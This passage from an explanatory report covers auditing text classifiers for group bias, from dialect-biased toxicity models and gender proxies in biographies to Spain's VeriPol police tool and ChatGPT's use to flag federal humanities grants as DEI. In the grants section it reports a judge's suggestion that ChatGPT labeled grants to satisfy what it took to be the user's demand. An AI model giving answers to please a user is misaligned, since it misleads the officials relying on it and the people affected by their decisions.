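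To find the words responsible, Sap and colleagues trained a logistic regression on single words and plotted each word's weight against how strongly the dialect model linked it to African American English. In the larger collection, two spellings of a reclaimed racial slur, which many black speakers use in a friendly way, had the highest weights for "hateful". The team then removed all tweets containing a given word and recalculated the correlation between dialect and label. Removing tweets with the two spellings lowered the correlation for "hateful" from 0.141 to 0.047 but raised it for "abusive" from 0.355 to 0.376. Almost no other word made much difference. One term therefore accounted for most of the association with "hateful", while the association with "abusive" was spread over many words.

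Classifiers can learn that an offensive word has harmless uses. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) cite HateCheck tests in which four hate speech models nearly always classified harmless profanity correctly, such as "That's a great fucking idea", but did so for harmless uses of reclaimed slurs only about 18% to 40% of the time. The researchers suggest that harmless profanity is common in training data and friendly uses of slurs are not.

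Later studies found the same dialect bias elsewhere. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found it in classifiers trained on five collections of tweets. *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (Resende, Nery and colleagues, 2024) found it in most of the tools it tested, on transcripts of spoken interviews and on text from YouTube and Twitter. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) found that toxic-bert, a widely used public model, scored African American English 1.8 times as toxic on average. That ratio doesn't measure how many harmless comments a website would remove, which depends on the toxicity score the site sets as its threshold for removal.

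Evidence on current moderation models concerns languages rather than dialects. Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems, including two recent multilingual models, in 11 languages. In 51 of the 55 system-language pairs, the system was worse than an individual native speaker at telling harmful messages from harmless ones that look similar. They also found that if an auditor reports only false positives, a system can appear fairest in the language where it performs worst, because a system that misses nearly all harmful messages in a language also produces few false positives there.

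### How a classifier learns an author's group

Liu, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *The Authors Matter*, deliberately created this kind of bias to see how it arises. They trained a neural network to label tweets as happy or sad. Half the training tweets were happy and half were sad, with equal numbers by black and white authors, but 80% of the white authors' tweets were happy, compared with 20% of the black authors'. The network mislabeled 63% of the happy tweets by black authors as sad, compared with 21% of those by white authors. In one example, it labeled a tweet happy when it contained "yes" and "going", but sad when those words were replaced with "yup" and "goin".

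They found similar patterns for gender and age when the task was to predict whether a tweet mentions another user. Because the team chose the imbalance, these figures show that a classifier can learn from writing style, but they don't measure how large the effect is in ordinary training data.

To check which words the network used, they trained a second one to guess the author's group from the same tweets. For each network, they trained an explainer that divides a total importance of 1 among the words of a tweet. They then compared the two sets of scores using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the sets are identical and grows as they move apart. Here is an invented example for three words:

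| | "yup" | "goin" | "great" | Divergence from group scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing the author's group | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | |
| Sentiment, balanced training | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| Sentiment, skewed training | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.05 |

In the real experiments, when the training data were more skewed, the divergence was also smaller and the gap between groups in how often they got the positive label was larger. Skewed data thus led the networks to rely more on words that reveal the author's group.

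The team then added a layer that lowers the influence of such words. They trained it to help the classifier predict sentiment while making the author's group hard to guess. The gap in false positive rates for sentiment fell from 23.6 to 6.1 percentage points, and accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.6%. But on a hate speech task, the gap fell only from 78.6 to 76.0 points.

### Biographies without names or pronouns

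In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) studied what happens when developers remove the obvious signs of gender. They collected 397,340 online biographies of people in 28 occupations and deleted the first sentence of each, which states the occupation. They then trained three types of classifier to predict the occupation from the remaining text: a logistic regression on words, another on averaged word embeddings, and a neural network with attention.

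The logistic regression on words correctly classified 71% of male surgeons but 54.5% of female surgeons. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test set and 11.6% of those it classified correctly, so a recruiter who relied on it would see a smaller share of women than the profession contains. In other occupations too, the classifiers tended to do worse on whichever gender was in the minority.

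The team next deleted first names and 11 words such as "she", "his" and "mrs" and retrained the classifiers. Overall accuracy stayed about the same and the gender gaps shrank, but some remained large. For the logistic regression on words, the correlation between an occupation's share of women and the gap in women's favor fell only from 0.85 to 0.74. This classifier would pass a counterfactual swap test despite the remaining gaps, like the fraud classifier that reacts to "mosque".

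The edited biographies still contained information about gender. The team trained new classifiers to predict gender from them, using equal numbers of men and women from each of 21 occupations so that occupation alone could not predict it. The classifier using word counts was right 65.5% of the time and the neural network 68.2%, compared with 50% by chance.

To find the words responsible, De-Arteaga and colleagues added up the attention weights that the gender-guessing network gave each word. "Women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female" consistently had the highest totals. The network that predicts occupations gave "women" more attention after the deletions in every occupation, which suggests that it used the word as a substitute for the missing pronouns.

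This evidence is weaker than the error rates. Attention doesn't measure a word's effect on the output, and adding it up favors common words. The word "women" also received attention in occupations with little or no gender gap. Three of the five words are ordinary identity terms that a longer deletion list would have caught, but the team considered it infeasible to delete every word correlated with gender because there are so many. A more direct test would be to remove "women" from the biographies and see whether the classifier correctly classifies more female surgeons.

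The deletions also had an unexpected effect on biographies that still contained "she": the retrained network assigned far more attention to the word than the original network had. Its training biographies did not contain "she", but its word embeddings came from other text and already linked "she" to related words. A developer who removes pronouns from the training data therefore also has to remove them from every document the classifier later processes.

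A list of gendered words can miss most of what a model uses. In *Detecting Gender Stereotypical Language using Model-agnostic and Model-specific Explanations*, Jeyaraj and Delany (2025) trained BERT to recognize gender stereotypes, then used LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and attention to find the words that most influenced it. With every method, over 95% of these words were not gendered. Pronouns rarely appeared among them, possibly because the researchers ignored scores for stopwords (very common words, usually including "he" and "she").

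### Child protection notes

In official records, an official often wrote the words, rather than the person the decision affects. Field, Coston and colleagues (2023), in *Examining risks of racial biases in NLP tools for child protective services*, studied 3.1 million notes by caseworkers and others in one unnamed US county. They compared notes about black and white families, using the race that workers had recorded.

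The researchers first looked for words that were more common in notes about one group. For black families these included "belt", "bus" and "shelter", and for white families "heroin", "anxiety" and "therapist". Such differences may reflect why families came to the agency's attention. To separate style from topic, the researchers then looked for pairs of words that appear in similar contexts but are associated with different groups. Notes about black families used "whooped" where others used "spanked", and "informed" where others used "stated". Some of this wording comes from the families, whom caseworkers often quote without quotation marks. A classifier could therefore react to a family's dialect even though a caseworker wrote the text.

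The team then tested whether adding notes to an existing risk model would increase racial disparities. The model predicts whether a child will be removed from home within two years, using 818 items of structured data such as previous referrals. The new version also used TF-IDF values for the 1,000 words with the highest and lowest weights in a logistic regression. Both versions flagged the quarter of cases with the highest scores. The table gives the rate for black children minus the rate for white children, in percentage points.

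| Measure | Structured data only | With notes added |
|---|---|---|
| False positives, all test cases | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| False positives, cases with notes | 2.7 | 6.2 |
| False negatives, all test cases | −2.9 | −4.0 |
| False negatives, cases with notes | −0.9 | −4.4 |

Field and colleagues conclude that there is little evidence of greater racial bias, which fits the figures for all test cases. But only 29% of those cases had any notes. Among them, the racial gap in false positives more than doubled, while the model missed fewer of the black children who were later removed from home. Adding the notes raised the overall false positive rate in these cases from 32% to 40%, because the model tended to treat the existence of notes as a sign of risk. An auditor should therefore report error rates separately for cases that include text. Removal from home is also an imperfect measure of risk, because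 removal decisions may be racially biased too.

The clearest disparity was in software that finds people's names in text. In the case notes, the widely used program spaCy found 73% of white clients' first names and 61% of black clients'. The best program found 98% and 96%. The programs tended to miss unusual spellings and names that are also ordinary words, such as "Precious". If a caseworker uses such a tool to find relatives who could take in a child, black children may be placed with strangers more often. The team found no significant difference in software that works out which words refer to the same person or thing, but they had only 165 notes to test it on.

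### Swiss court judgments

*Towards Explainability and Fairness in Swiss Judgement Prediction* (Santosh, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2024) applies occlusion to whole sentences. Its classifiers use the facts of a case to predict whether Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court will approve or dismiss it. Three legal experts labeled passages in 108 cases as supporting the judgment, opposing it or neutral. The researchers then deleted one to four sentences with the same label at a time and checked whether the classifier's confidence rose or fell.

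The results agreed poorly with the experts' markings. On a scale from 0 to 100, the F1 scores for supporting passages were 15–27 in German, 40–49 in French and 11–20 in Italian, and those for opposing passages were below 4. These low scores partly reflect the scoring rule, which uses only the direction in which the confidence changes. A passage therefore counts as neutral only if deleting it leaves the confidence exactly the same. About 89% of the German test passages were neutral, and for these even a tiny change would count as a mistake.

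A second test looked for bias linked to the lower court that heard the case. The facts usually name this court, in about seven words out of 350. The researchers replaced the name with those of other courts and left everything else unchanged. With a model trained only on German cases, 2.3% of the replacements turned a predicted approval into a dismissal and 0.4% did the reverse. For Italian cases, training on all three languages raised the F1 score from 67.8 to 70.6, but it also made the predictions depend more on the court's name. The share of replacements that turned an approval into a dismissal rose from 0.1% to 4.9%, and the reverse from 1.2% to 4.2%.

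A court's name can reveal where someone lives, even though it is not a protected characteristic. Auditors can replace the name with another court's to see which places the classifier favors, which deleting the name would not show. They can run the same test on any office, school or district named in a public body's files.

### Strong scores on wrong decisions

A high attribution score does not necessarily mean that a classifier's decision was well founded. *Explaining News Bias Detection* (Ghosh, 2025) used SHAP to compare two classifiers that label sentences from news articles as slanted or neutral. For one, called bias-detector, words scored higher on average in false alarms than in correct detections. The other, a RoBERTa model with extra training on news, showed the opposite pattern.

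Even in bias-detector, a single word's scores could differ from the average pattern. "Illegal" scored 0.35 in correct detections and 0.14 in false alarms. The comparison is also based on few errors, 37 false alarms from bias-detector and 12 from the other model. Sentence length could explain part of the difference, because SHAP scores add up to a fixed total and a short sentence divides that total among fewer words.

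The paper gives false positive rates of 15.6% and 5.7%, but these match the share of false positives among the sentences chosen for SHAP analysis (37 of 237 and 12 of 212). The reported accuracy, precision and recall imply a test set of about 1,000 sentences, 441 of them neutral, so the actual rates are about 8.4% and 2.7%.

The SHAP formula doesn't use the correct label, so there is no reason to expect high scores to go with correct decisions. If a classifier has learned a false association with a word, that word will get a high score when the classifier applies the association. To find out whether "illegal" leads to mistakes, an auditor needs sentences that people have labeled independently.

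### Finding proxy words without a list

A proxy word matters when the classifier reacts to it and one group's texts contain it more often. For a logistic regression on word counts, these two factors multiply. The difference between groups A and B in the average sum z is

mean z_A − mean z_B = Σ_i weight_i × (average count in A − average count in B)

Suppose the fraud classifier that reacts to "mosque" also has weights for "casino" and "brother". An auditor could compare letters from honest applicants as follows:

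| Word | Weight | Average count, Muslims | Average count, others | Contribution to the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| casino | 2.0 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| mosque | 1.5 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.44 |
| brother | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.12 |

"Casino" has the largest weight but contributes nothing to the difference, while "brother" would be easy to overlook in a list of weights. For a transformer, the auditor can score words with integrated gradients or Shapley values instead. The auditor adds up each word's scores within each group, divides by the number of texts in that group, and subtracts one group's average from the other's. If every text has the same baseline output, these differences add up to the difference in average output between the groups.

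The auditor should compare only texts with the same correct label, as the table does and as De-Arteaga and colleagues did by balancing each occupation. Otherwise, the ranking will include words like "heroin", which may be more common in one group's files because the cases differ. In a vocabulary of 10,000 words, about 500 will also show a "significant" difference at the 5% level by chance, even if the groups write identically. The auditor can therefore find candidate words in one half of the texts and check them in the other.

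The auditor then replaces each candidate word and runs the classifier again. Field and colleagues' method for finding near-synonyms can supply replacements, such as "spanked" for "whooped", that usually keep the sentence natural and its meaning close to the original. The auditor should also replace all the candidates at once and recalculate the group error gap. If the gap hardly changes, other words or features must be responsible.

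### What group data this requires

To rank words this way, the auditor must know which group each text in the sample belongs to. People's own answers are the best source. Sap and colleagues had tweets from 4,132 survey participants who reported their race, though only 374 were African American. Public bodies may already hold such data, but records like those in the child protection study reflect how staff perceived someone's race, which can differ from how that person identifies. In third-person biographies, pronouns are a convenient substitute, at least for people who use "he" or "she".

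Estimating the group from the text is easier but less reliable. In the survey data, the correlation between the dialect model's estimates and being African American was only 0.21. Such a model also identifies groups by the words it has learned, so it will tend to find those words again and miss others. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) warns that detecting dialect from writing is contested and that the result can act as a proxy for race. An agency that estimated applicants' race this way would create sensitive data about people who never provided it.

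The auditor needs group data only for a sample, and that data never has to be given to the classifier. The sample must be large enough to measure errors. With 400 harmless texts from each group and false positive rates near 10%, the gap between two groups' rates has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. Without any group data, the auditor can only read the list of influential words and guess which ones are proxies, which is much easier for "mosque" than for "informed".

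## Word weights in classifiers used by public bodies

Public bodies seldom publish the word weights of classifiers that affect people's lives, but VeriPol's have been public since 2018. The Spanish National Police used this tool from 2018 to 2024 to estimate the probability that someone who reported a robbery was lying. Quijano-Sánchez, Liberatore and colleagues developed it with the police and published a table of its weights in *Applying automatic text-based detection of deceptive language to police reports* (2018). VeriPol is a logistic regression, like the toy toxicity classifier, so outsiders can work out much of how a given word affected its estimate.

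### How the researchers built VeriPol

The training data were 1,122 robbery reports from 2015, of which 588 were false and 534 true. One police officer with long experience of interrogation labeled them over two years and set aside many that were hard to classify. *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España* (Martínez Garay, 2025), an assessment by researchers in Valencia, states that both labels were based on proof, typically a confession for the false reports and evidence of a real robbery for the true ones.

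Software reduced each word to its dictionary form, dropped very common words and counted the rest. It also counted sentences and grammatical types such as articles and negations. Each count then entered the data in four versions:

- a yes/no variable, which is 1 if the word occurs at all and 0 otherwise
- a frequency, which is the number of times the word occurs
- the natural logarithm of that number
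- a ratio, which relates the number to the length of the text.

The team reduced this large set of variables in two steps. They first dropped words that occurred in 1% of the reports or fewer (at most 11 reports). Then they ran LASSO, a regression that penalizes the sum of the absolute weights, which drives many weights to exactly zero. They kept only the variables with nonzero weights. They then fitted the final weights with a ridge logistic regression, which penalizes the sum of the squared weights and so shrinks them without removing any.

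A word can be missing from the table because it was too rare or because LASSO preferred another word that occurs in the same reports. Either could explain why "Moroccan" is missing. The model does not use the word in either case, but it may still treat Moroccans' reports differently through other words, just as the fraud classifier treats Muslims differently through "mosque". The table may also be incomplete, since it lists about 130 variables and the paper's settings for a competing method imply 160.

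### The yes/no weights as odds

A positive weight raises the estimated probability that a report is false. The yes/no weights are the easiest to interpret because they convert directly into odds multipliers, as in the toy toxicity classifier. The last column applies each multiplier to a report that would otherwise have a 50% probability of being false.

| Word | Weight | Odds of "false" multiplied by | New probability |
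|---|---|---|---|
| day | 0.48 | 1.62 | 62% |
| lawyer | 0.43 | 1.54 | 61% |
| insurance | 0.19 | 1.21 | 55% |
| black | 0.10 | 1.11 | 53% |
| brunette/dark-skinned | −0.10 | 0.90 | 47% |
| Chinese | −0.37 | 0.69 | 41% |
| bus | −0.52 | 0.60 | 37% |

No single word in the table would decide most cases, but small effects add up. The first four words together raise the probability from 50% to 77%. Some words appear in the table again as a different type of variable, so their yes/no weight is only part of their effect.

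Even the developers seem to have misread the model's intercept of 0.1513. On the log-odds scale, it corresponds to a 54% probability of "false", but they conclude from it that the model initially presumes every report to be true. This makes little practical difference, since no real report has a value of zero for every variable.

Three of the words in the table could refer to a person's ethnicity or skin color. Quijano-Sánchez and colleagues explain that "black" refers to clothes, which are mentioned more often in false reports. This is plausible because a complainant who invents an attacker may describe little more than dark clothing. However, the model counts the word whatever it describes, so the word also shifts a truthful report of a black attacker toward "false" by the same small amount.

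The paper gives "dark-skinned" as one of two translations of a single Spanish word. The word's weight is nearly the same as those of "hair" (−0.104), "thin" (−0.095) and "centimeter" (−0.094). This supports the developers' view that the model rewards any physical description of the attacker. If skin color itself mattered much, the word's weight would probably stand out.

"Chinese" stands out, with more than three times the weight of "dark-skinned", and the paper doesn't explain why. The word might describe the victim, the attacker or a shop. If it usually describes victims, the tool was more likely to accept reports from Chinese people than from others, but if it usually describes attackers, the tool was more likely to accept accusations against Chinese people. An auditor would need the original texts to find out how the word was used.

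### Four scales in one table

"Chinese" has a second weight, −52.58, which is multiplied by the word's share of all the words in the report. In a 400-word report that mentions "Chinese" once, that share is 1/400, or 0.0025. The contribution is −52.58 × 0.0025 = −0.13, about a third of the −0.37 that the yes/no variable contributes. Together they come to −0.50, which multiplies the odds of "false" by 0.61.

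The same calculation changes the order of other words:

| Word | Type | Weight | Contribution of one mention in 400 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| lawyer | yes/no | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Apple | yes/no | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| helmet | ratio | 26.93 | 0.07 |
| iPhone | ratio | 25.56 | 0.06 |
| even | ratio | −72.32 | −0.18 |

(The paper defines the ratio for words unclearly, but its account of the word "disregard", discussed below, only makes sense if the ratio is the count divided by the length of the text.)

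Quijano-Sánchez and colleagues warn that readers cannot compare weights of different types. In 2025 the Spanish investigative newsroom Civio published *Spanish National Police stop using Veripol*, with a game based on the weights and a list of about 30 words. Civio leaves out the warning, mixes all the types in the list and tells readers that a higher value means a greater influence. In a 400-word report, one mention of "Apple" has almost four times the effect of one mention of "iPhone", although the list gives "Apple" 0.23 and "iPhone" 25.56. The 0.19 listed for "barely" is the weight for a whole class of conjunctions. AlgorithmWatch's *Spanish National Police Halts Veripol, Its Flagship AI To Detect False Reports* repeats the list and the claim that higher values mean greater influence.

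To compare words properly, an auditor has to multiply each weight by a typical value of its variable.

### A legal phrase and the missing place names

The word "disregard" has the second-highest ratio weight toward "false", at 29.91. It appears in every report, in a standard sentence about the legal consequences of giving a statement "in disregard of the truth", so the weight does not show that liars use the word more often. Its ratio depends mainly on the length of the text. The word contributes 0.15 in a 200-word report and 0.04 in an 800-word one, which gives the shorter report about 12% higher odds of "false" from this variable alone. An occlusion score would be just as misleading, because deleting the word would lower the output even though no complainant chose to use it.

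Other variables also raise the odds of a "false" classification for people who could say little. Negations have a ratio weight of 28.60, so ten of them in a 400-word report double the odds of "false". The paper's examples include statements that the victim could not see or recognize the attacker, was not injured, or did not go to a medical facility. Someone robbed from behind and left unhurt could truthfully say all of these things, as could a tourist or recent immigrant who doesn't know enough Spanish to describe a face.

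These variables are more likely than the three ethnic words to cause differences in error rates between groups, but only the error rates for each group could confirm that. The Valencia researchers asked the police whether the training reports represented different ages, regions and social backgrounds. The police answered only that the reports must be representative.

The developers guarded against one kind of bias by deleting the names of provinces and regions. In 2015, the share of robbery reports that police identified as false ranged from 0% to 20% across urban areas. Experts told the team that this variation reflected how skilled officers were at detecting false reports and how much priority they gave them, rather than how honest the local people were. If the names had been kept, the classifier could have rated a report as more likely to be false because it mentioned a city where police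 detected more false reports.

This reasoning applies to people as well as places. If officers pressed young men harder than others for a confession, they would uncover more of young men's lies, and the classifier would give more weight to words typical of young men's reports. Deleting place names would not correct this, and it would also leave in local vocabulary that could stand in for a place name.

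### What officers contributed to the labels and the texts

A table of weights doesn't show whether the labels were right. Because a single person assigned the labels, nobody can check how often a second labeler would have agreed. Indirect evidence comes from two other police officers, who judged 659 of the reports from the text alone and matched the labels 76% and 73% of the time. VeriPol matched them 93% of the time. The developers take this as evidence that the tool finds patterns people miss, but it had been trained on the same labeler's decisions, unlike the two officers.

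The reports labeled false were also generally those in which police had caught the person lying. Martínez Garay points out that VeriPol may therefore be unable to recognize the lies that experienced officers miss, although the police wanted the tool partly to find such lies.

An officer listens to the complainant and then types the statement. AlgorithmWatch's *Spanish police plan to extend use of its lie-detector* (2020) quotes one officer as saying, "We never do a strict transcription of what the complainant says". Several words in the table, such as "aforementioned" and the phrase for placing something on record, are plainly police language. As with the child protection notes, a weight may reflect the official's style or opinion. An officer who believes a victim may ask more questions and type a longer statement, which VeriPol rates as more likely to be true. Martínez Garay raised this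 problem with the police, who said they knew about it and that an officer always made the final decision.

AlgorithmWatch also reports that training for the tool taught officers to write text that the software could process. Once officers know which words matter, the weights can stop working as they did on the 2015 reports. One officer said that "pocketknife" could be enough for VeriPol to classify a report as true, but that word is not in the published table. The officer may have been mistaken, or the model may have changed, since Martínez Garay found that about 1,000 new reports went into it during its first year of operation. An audit based on a published paper can miss such changes in the deployed classifier.

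### How many flagged reports would be false

When the developers tested VeriPol on the 1,122 reports, it caught 545 of the 588 false ones (92.7%) and wrongly flagged 52 of the 534 true ones (9.7%). They scored each report with a model trained on the others, but it is unclear from the paper whether they also repeated the choice of variables each time. If they chose the variables once, using every report, each test report helped determine which words were used to classify it, and the results look better than they should. Leaving out the hard cases will also have inflated the results.

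Even if these error rates are right, their consequences depend on how common false reports are. More than half of the test reports were false, so 91% of the flagged ones were too. Official statistics put the rate of proven false reports among all robbery reports in 2015 at 3.98%. Out of 10,000 reports at that rate:

| | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| False reports | 398 | 369 |
| True reports | 9,602 | 935 |
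| Total | 10,000 | 1,304 |

Without any change to the word weights, only 28% of the flagged reports (369 of 1,304) would be false. The other 72% would come from people who had really been robbed.

The developers argue that the true rate of false reports is much higher, because about 81% of robberies remain unsolved and the police department most successful at detecting false reports found 57.68% of its reports to be false. If that rate held nationally, about 93% of flagged reports would be false. But unsolved robberies are weak evidence of lying because, as Martínez Garay notes, a quick attack by a stranger is hard to solve. The department with the highest rate is also a poor guide to the average.

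In a June 2017 pilot, VeriPol scored all new robbery reports and all open cases from that year in the cities of Murcia and Málaga, over one week in each city. Police interrogated people whose reports had a high probability of being false, and 83.54% of those interrogated confessed. This result seems to support the developers, but the paper doesn't give the total number of reports that VeriPol flagged. Civio incorrectly presents the 83.54% as a share of all flagged reports.

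That difference alone could explain much of the gap between 28% and 83.54%. Investigators may have started with the highest-scoring reports or with people they already suspected, either of which would raise the share of confessions. Open cases may also contain more false reports than new ones. With the published error rates, 83.54% of flagged reports would be false if about 35% of all reports were false.

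Quijano-Sánchez and colleagues call the confession ratio a lower bound on precision, since some liars may not have confessed. The ratio is a lower bound only if every confession was true and the people interrogated were typical of everyone the tool flagged. The officers knew the tool's result when they questioned people, which could have made them press harder. The number of cases closed is also uncertain, because the paper's text gives 64 and its table gives 80.

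VeriPol's figures from regular use don't fit its published error rates well. A source at the Interior Ministry told AlgorithmWatch that VeriPol flagged about one complaint in 20. But at the published rates, it flags 9.7% of true reports and 92.7% of false ones, so it should flag at least 9.7% of all complaints, whatever the mix. Either the police used a stricter threshold than 0.5, the tool behaved differently in practice, or the source meant the share of complaints that police finally classed as false. The last explanation fits the data from 2019, when VeriPol processed 49,702 complaints and 2,338 (4.7%) led to a case for false reporting.

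### The Valencia assessment and the end of VeriPol

The assessment first appeared in English as *Three predictive policing approaches in Spain* (Martínez Garay, Boix Palop and colleagues, 2024). A human rights organization commissioned it, and the researchers finished their work in November 2022. Their only sources were the developers' publications, a few conversations with officers, one meeting with the police planning unit and some charts the unit sent afterward.

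Their strongest argument is against the supposed 57% rate of false reports. According to the police charts, between 2.4% and 5.0% of violent robbery reports turned out to be false in each year from 2014 to 2022, both before and after VeriPol arrived. If more than half of all reports were false, VeriPol was missing nearly all of the false ones, so it cannot also have caught over 90% of them. Officers were free to ignore the tool and often did, but it still processed so many complaints in 2019 that a 57% rate would have meant about 28,000 false ones, 12 times as many as the police found.

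The researchers also found that nobody was checking VeriPol. The developers had provided it for free but wanted payment for maintenance, and the contract was still pending. Apart from additions in its first year, the tool was therefore still classifying reports based on the language and stolen goods of 2015. The police had not measured its accuracy in daily use, so they did not encourage officers to rely on it. In 2022, they had run only 3,762 reports through it by October.

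The ministry had credited VeriPol with deterring false reports, but the number of false robbery reports started to fall after 2015, three years before the launch. A change in the law and a Supreme Court ruling in 2018 also made it harder to prosecute people for inventing a robbery, which gave officers less reason to record such cases.

The police told Civio that they stopped using VeriPol on October 21, 2024. The ministry said this was because the tool had no validity in judicial proceedings, although officers had only ever been supposed to use its results as leads. That reason doesn't concern the tool's accuracy or its treatment of any group. Civio notes that the decision came three months after Spain's official gazette published the EU's AI Act, which sets stricter requirements for polygraph-like systems, but the ministry did not cite the act.

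Civio asked for technical documents on VeriPol in 2023. The country's transparency council ordered the ministry to hand them over, but the ministry sent links to press releases instead. It later refused to disclose how many cases the tool had processed. Outsiders could study VeriPol's weights in detail, but they never learned how many honest victims it had flagged.

### Signalen and the Dutch algorithm register

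In the Netherlands, residents can write to their municipality about problems such as rubbish on a pavement, a dangerous junction or a noisy bar. Many municipalities sort these messages with Signalen, an open-source system that uses TF-IDF and logistic regression to choose a category, which determines the department that should respond. The technique is close to VeriPol's, but its mistakes are less serious here. A message in the wrong category goes to the wrong department, and someone has to pass it on.

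Public bodies describe such classifiers in a national Algorithm Register. In its entry, *Reports public space*, Amsterdam says it first trained its classifier on 300,000 earlier messages. When the classifier's certainty about a category is below 40%, an employee chooses the category. Staff also correct wrong categories, and the city uses the corrections to retrain the classifier. More complex models, including BERT, did worse in the city's tests.

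How useful the register is to an outsider depends on who filled in the entry. The Hague's entry, Algorithm Register's *Public space reports*, explains that the city adopted Amsterdam's technology. The small municipality of Waadhoeke mostly copied Amsterdam's wording into Algorithm Register's *Reports public space / Signals*, including the figure of 300,000 messages and a link to Amsterdam's privacy statement. The automatic English translation of Waadhoeke's entry states that the risks of automatic sorting outweigh the benefits, which is presumably the reverse of what the municipality meant.

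| | Amsterdam | The Hague | Waadhoeke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of model | given | given | given |
| Training data | 300,000 messages | old messages, no number | Amsterdam's number |
| Accuracy | F1 of 0.88 | none | none |
| Code | link to an article on the method | link to example code | none, but names a supplier |
| Data protection assessment | listed | listed | field left blank |
| Word weights | none | none | none |
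| Errors by group or district | none | none | none |

Amsterdam calls the accuracy figure "macro-weighted", which could mean that every category counts equally or that larger ones count more. If larger categories count more, the classifier could fail on a rare category without much effect on the score.

All three entries explain that a word like "the" gets a low weight and "rubbish" a higher one, but these weights are only the TF-IDF values. The regression weights, which connect "rubbish" to one department rather than another, don't appear anywhere. An outsider therefore can't check whether naming an ethnic group moves a complaint about litter into the category for nuisance caused by people, which might bring enforcement officers instead of street cleaners.

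Amsterdam withholds the training messages because people may have typed personal details into them. This is a good reason to keep the texts private, but it applies much less to the weights of common words. A city could publish the weights for all but the rare words, which might include names. Outsiders without the weights can use The Hague's link to train a similar classifier on other messages, but its weights would differ.

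### Federal grants sorted with ChatGPT

A prompted language model has no table of word weights to publish. The best-documented case of a public body using one as a classifier comes from the United States, where the government cancelled more than 1,400 grants in April 2025. The grants, worth over $100 million, were from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), an agency that funds scholarship. Two employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, had a central role in choosing which grants to cancel. The grant holders sued, and the employees' spreadsheets, prompt and testimony became part of the court record. Judge Colleen McMahon describes these in detail in her ruling (McMahon (2026), in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*).

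Fox first sorted grants with keyword searches. A spreadsheet tab headed "Detection Codes" listed terms such as "Tribal", "Immigrants", "Indigenous", "BIPOC", "Citizenship", "Melting Pot" and "Gay". He divided the grants into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants", labels he admitted were subjective. A keyword list is the easiest kind of text classifier to audit, because it shows exactly which words can flag a document. This list would flag both a history of citizenship in ancient Rome and a program for new immigrants.

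Fox then turned to grants that NEH staff had rated as unrelated to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). He gave ChatGPT each grant's short description and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to reply factually in under 120 characters, beginning with "Yes" or "No" followed by a brief explanation. Fox did not define DEI, and he testified that he was unsure how ChatGPT understood it. Neither employee read the grant applications.

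The design could only add grants to the list, because ChatGPT did not recheck those that staff had already linked to DEI. The words "at all" also set a very low threshold for a "yes". Raising the intercept in a logistic regression would have a similar effect, pushing every document toward "yes" regardless of its words.

McMahon describes four of the grants that ChatGPT classified as DEI:

- The first was for recovering damaged ancient writings attributed to Moses. ChatGPT's explanation connected the project to Jewish thought.
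- Another paid for research on China's persecution of the Uyghurs.
- A third was for a book about American women in Paris.
- The last was a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes. The explanation summarized the project, named nothing related to diversity and ended with "#DEI".

ChatGPT's explanations are the closest thing to word-level evidence in McMahon's account, but they are weak. The prompt made the model answer before explaining, so unless it had reasoned beforehand, the explanation could not have influenced the answer and may only be a plausible story about it. McMahon had to infer what mattered for the Uyghur and Paris grants, writing that the label was "apparently" due to the ethnic group or to the interest in women. According to the Authors Guild, one of the plaintiffs, she also suggested that ChatGPT may have answered to satisfy what it took to be the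 user's demand. The plastics explanation is consistent with that suggestion but cannot prove it, since it is only one odd answer.

Occlusion and counterfactual swaps would give better evidence, and the published prompt makes them possible. A researcher could replace "Jewish" with "Greek" in the description of the ancient writings, or "women" with "painters" in the one about Paris, and run the prompt many times on each version. This would show how the model behaves today, which may differ from how it behaved in March 2025. Nobody appears to have published such a test for these grants.

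Without needing such a test, McMahon ruled on May 7, 2026, that the cancellations violated the First Amendment and the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, and that DOGE had no authority to make them. *Judge says DOGE grant terminations are unlawful and 'troubling'* (Katersky and Charalambous, 2026) quotes her as saying that the government "blatantly used" race, gender and other protected characteristics. She also permanently barred the government from enforcing the cancellations (MTSU, *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*). The government could not shift responsibility to ChatGPT, which she called "the Government's chosen instrument", as quoted in the law firm Feldesman's newsletter (*Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants*).

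Officials in this case chose words like "Indigenous" as search terms, whereas most bias in toxicity classifiers comes from the model giving weight to words like "gay" that its developers wanted it to ignore. A high attribution score for "Indigenous" would have meant that the classifier was working as the officials intended, so an audit that looked only for unintended associations could have passed it.

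Word scores would not have explained every cancellation either. The agency's acting chairman testified that the aim was "a clean slate", and another NEH official said that DOGE's employees also rejected grants that didn't fit the new administration's priorities, so some grants might have been cancelled whatever ChatGPT had answered.

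## How people read highlighted words

Civio's list of VeriPol weights mixed different scales, but people also misjudge word scores that are all on the same scale. Most tools show the scores as highlights, darker for higher scores, and readers have to judge how much each word mattered. Several experiments have tested how accurately people read these highlights and what they conclude about the model.

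### The same color, read differently

In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 crowdworkers 150 short sentences from English reviews, which a model had supposedly classified by sentiment. For each sentence, the workers rated how important they thought one word was to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers had chosen the highlight colors at random. If people read highlights as intended, only the color should affect the rating.

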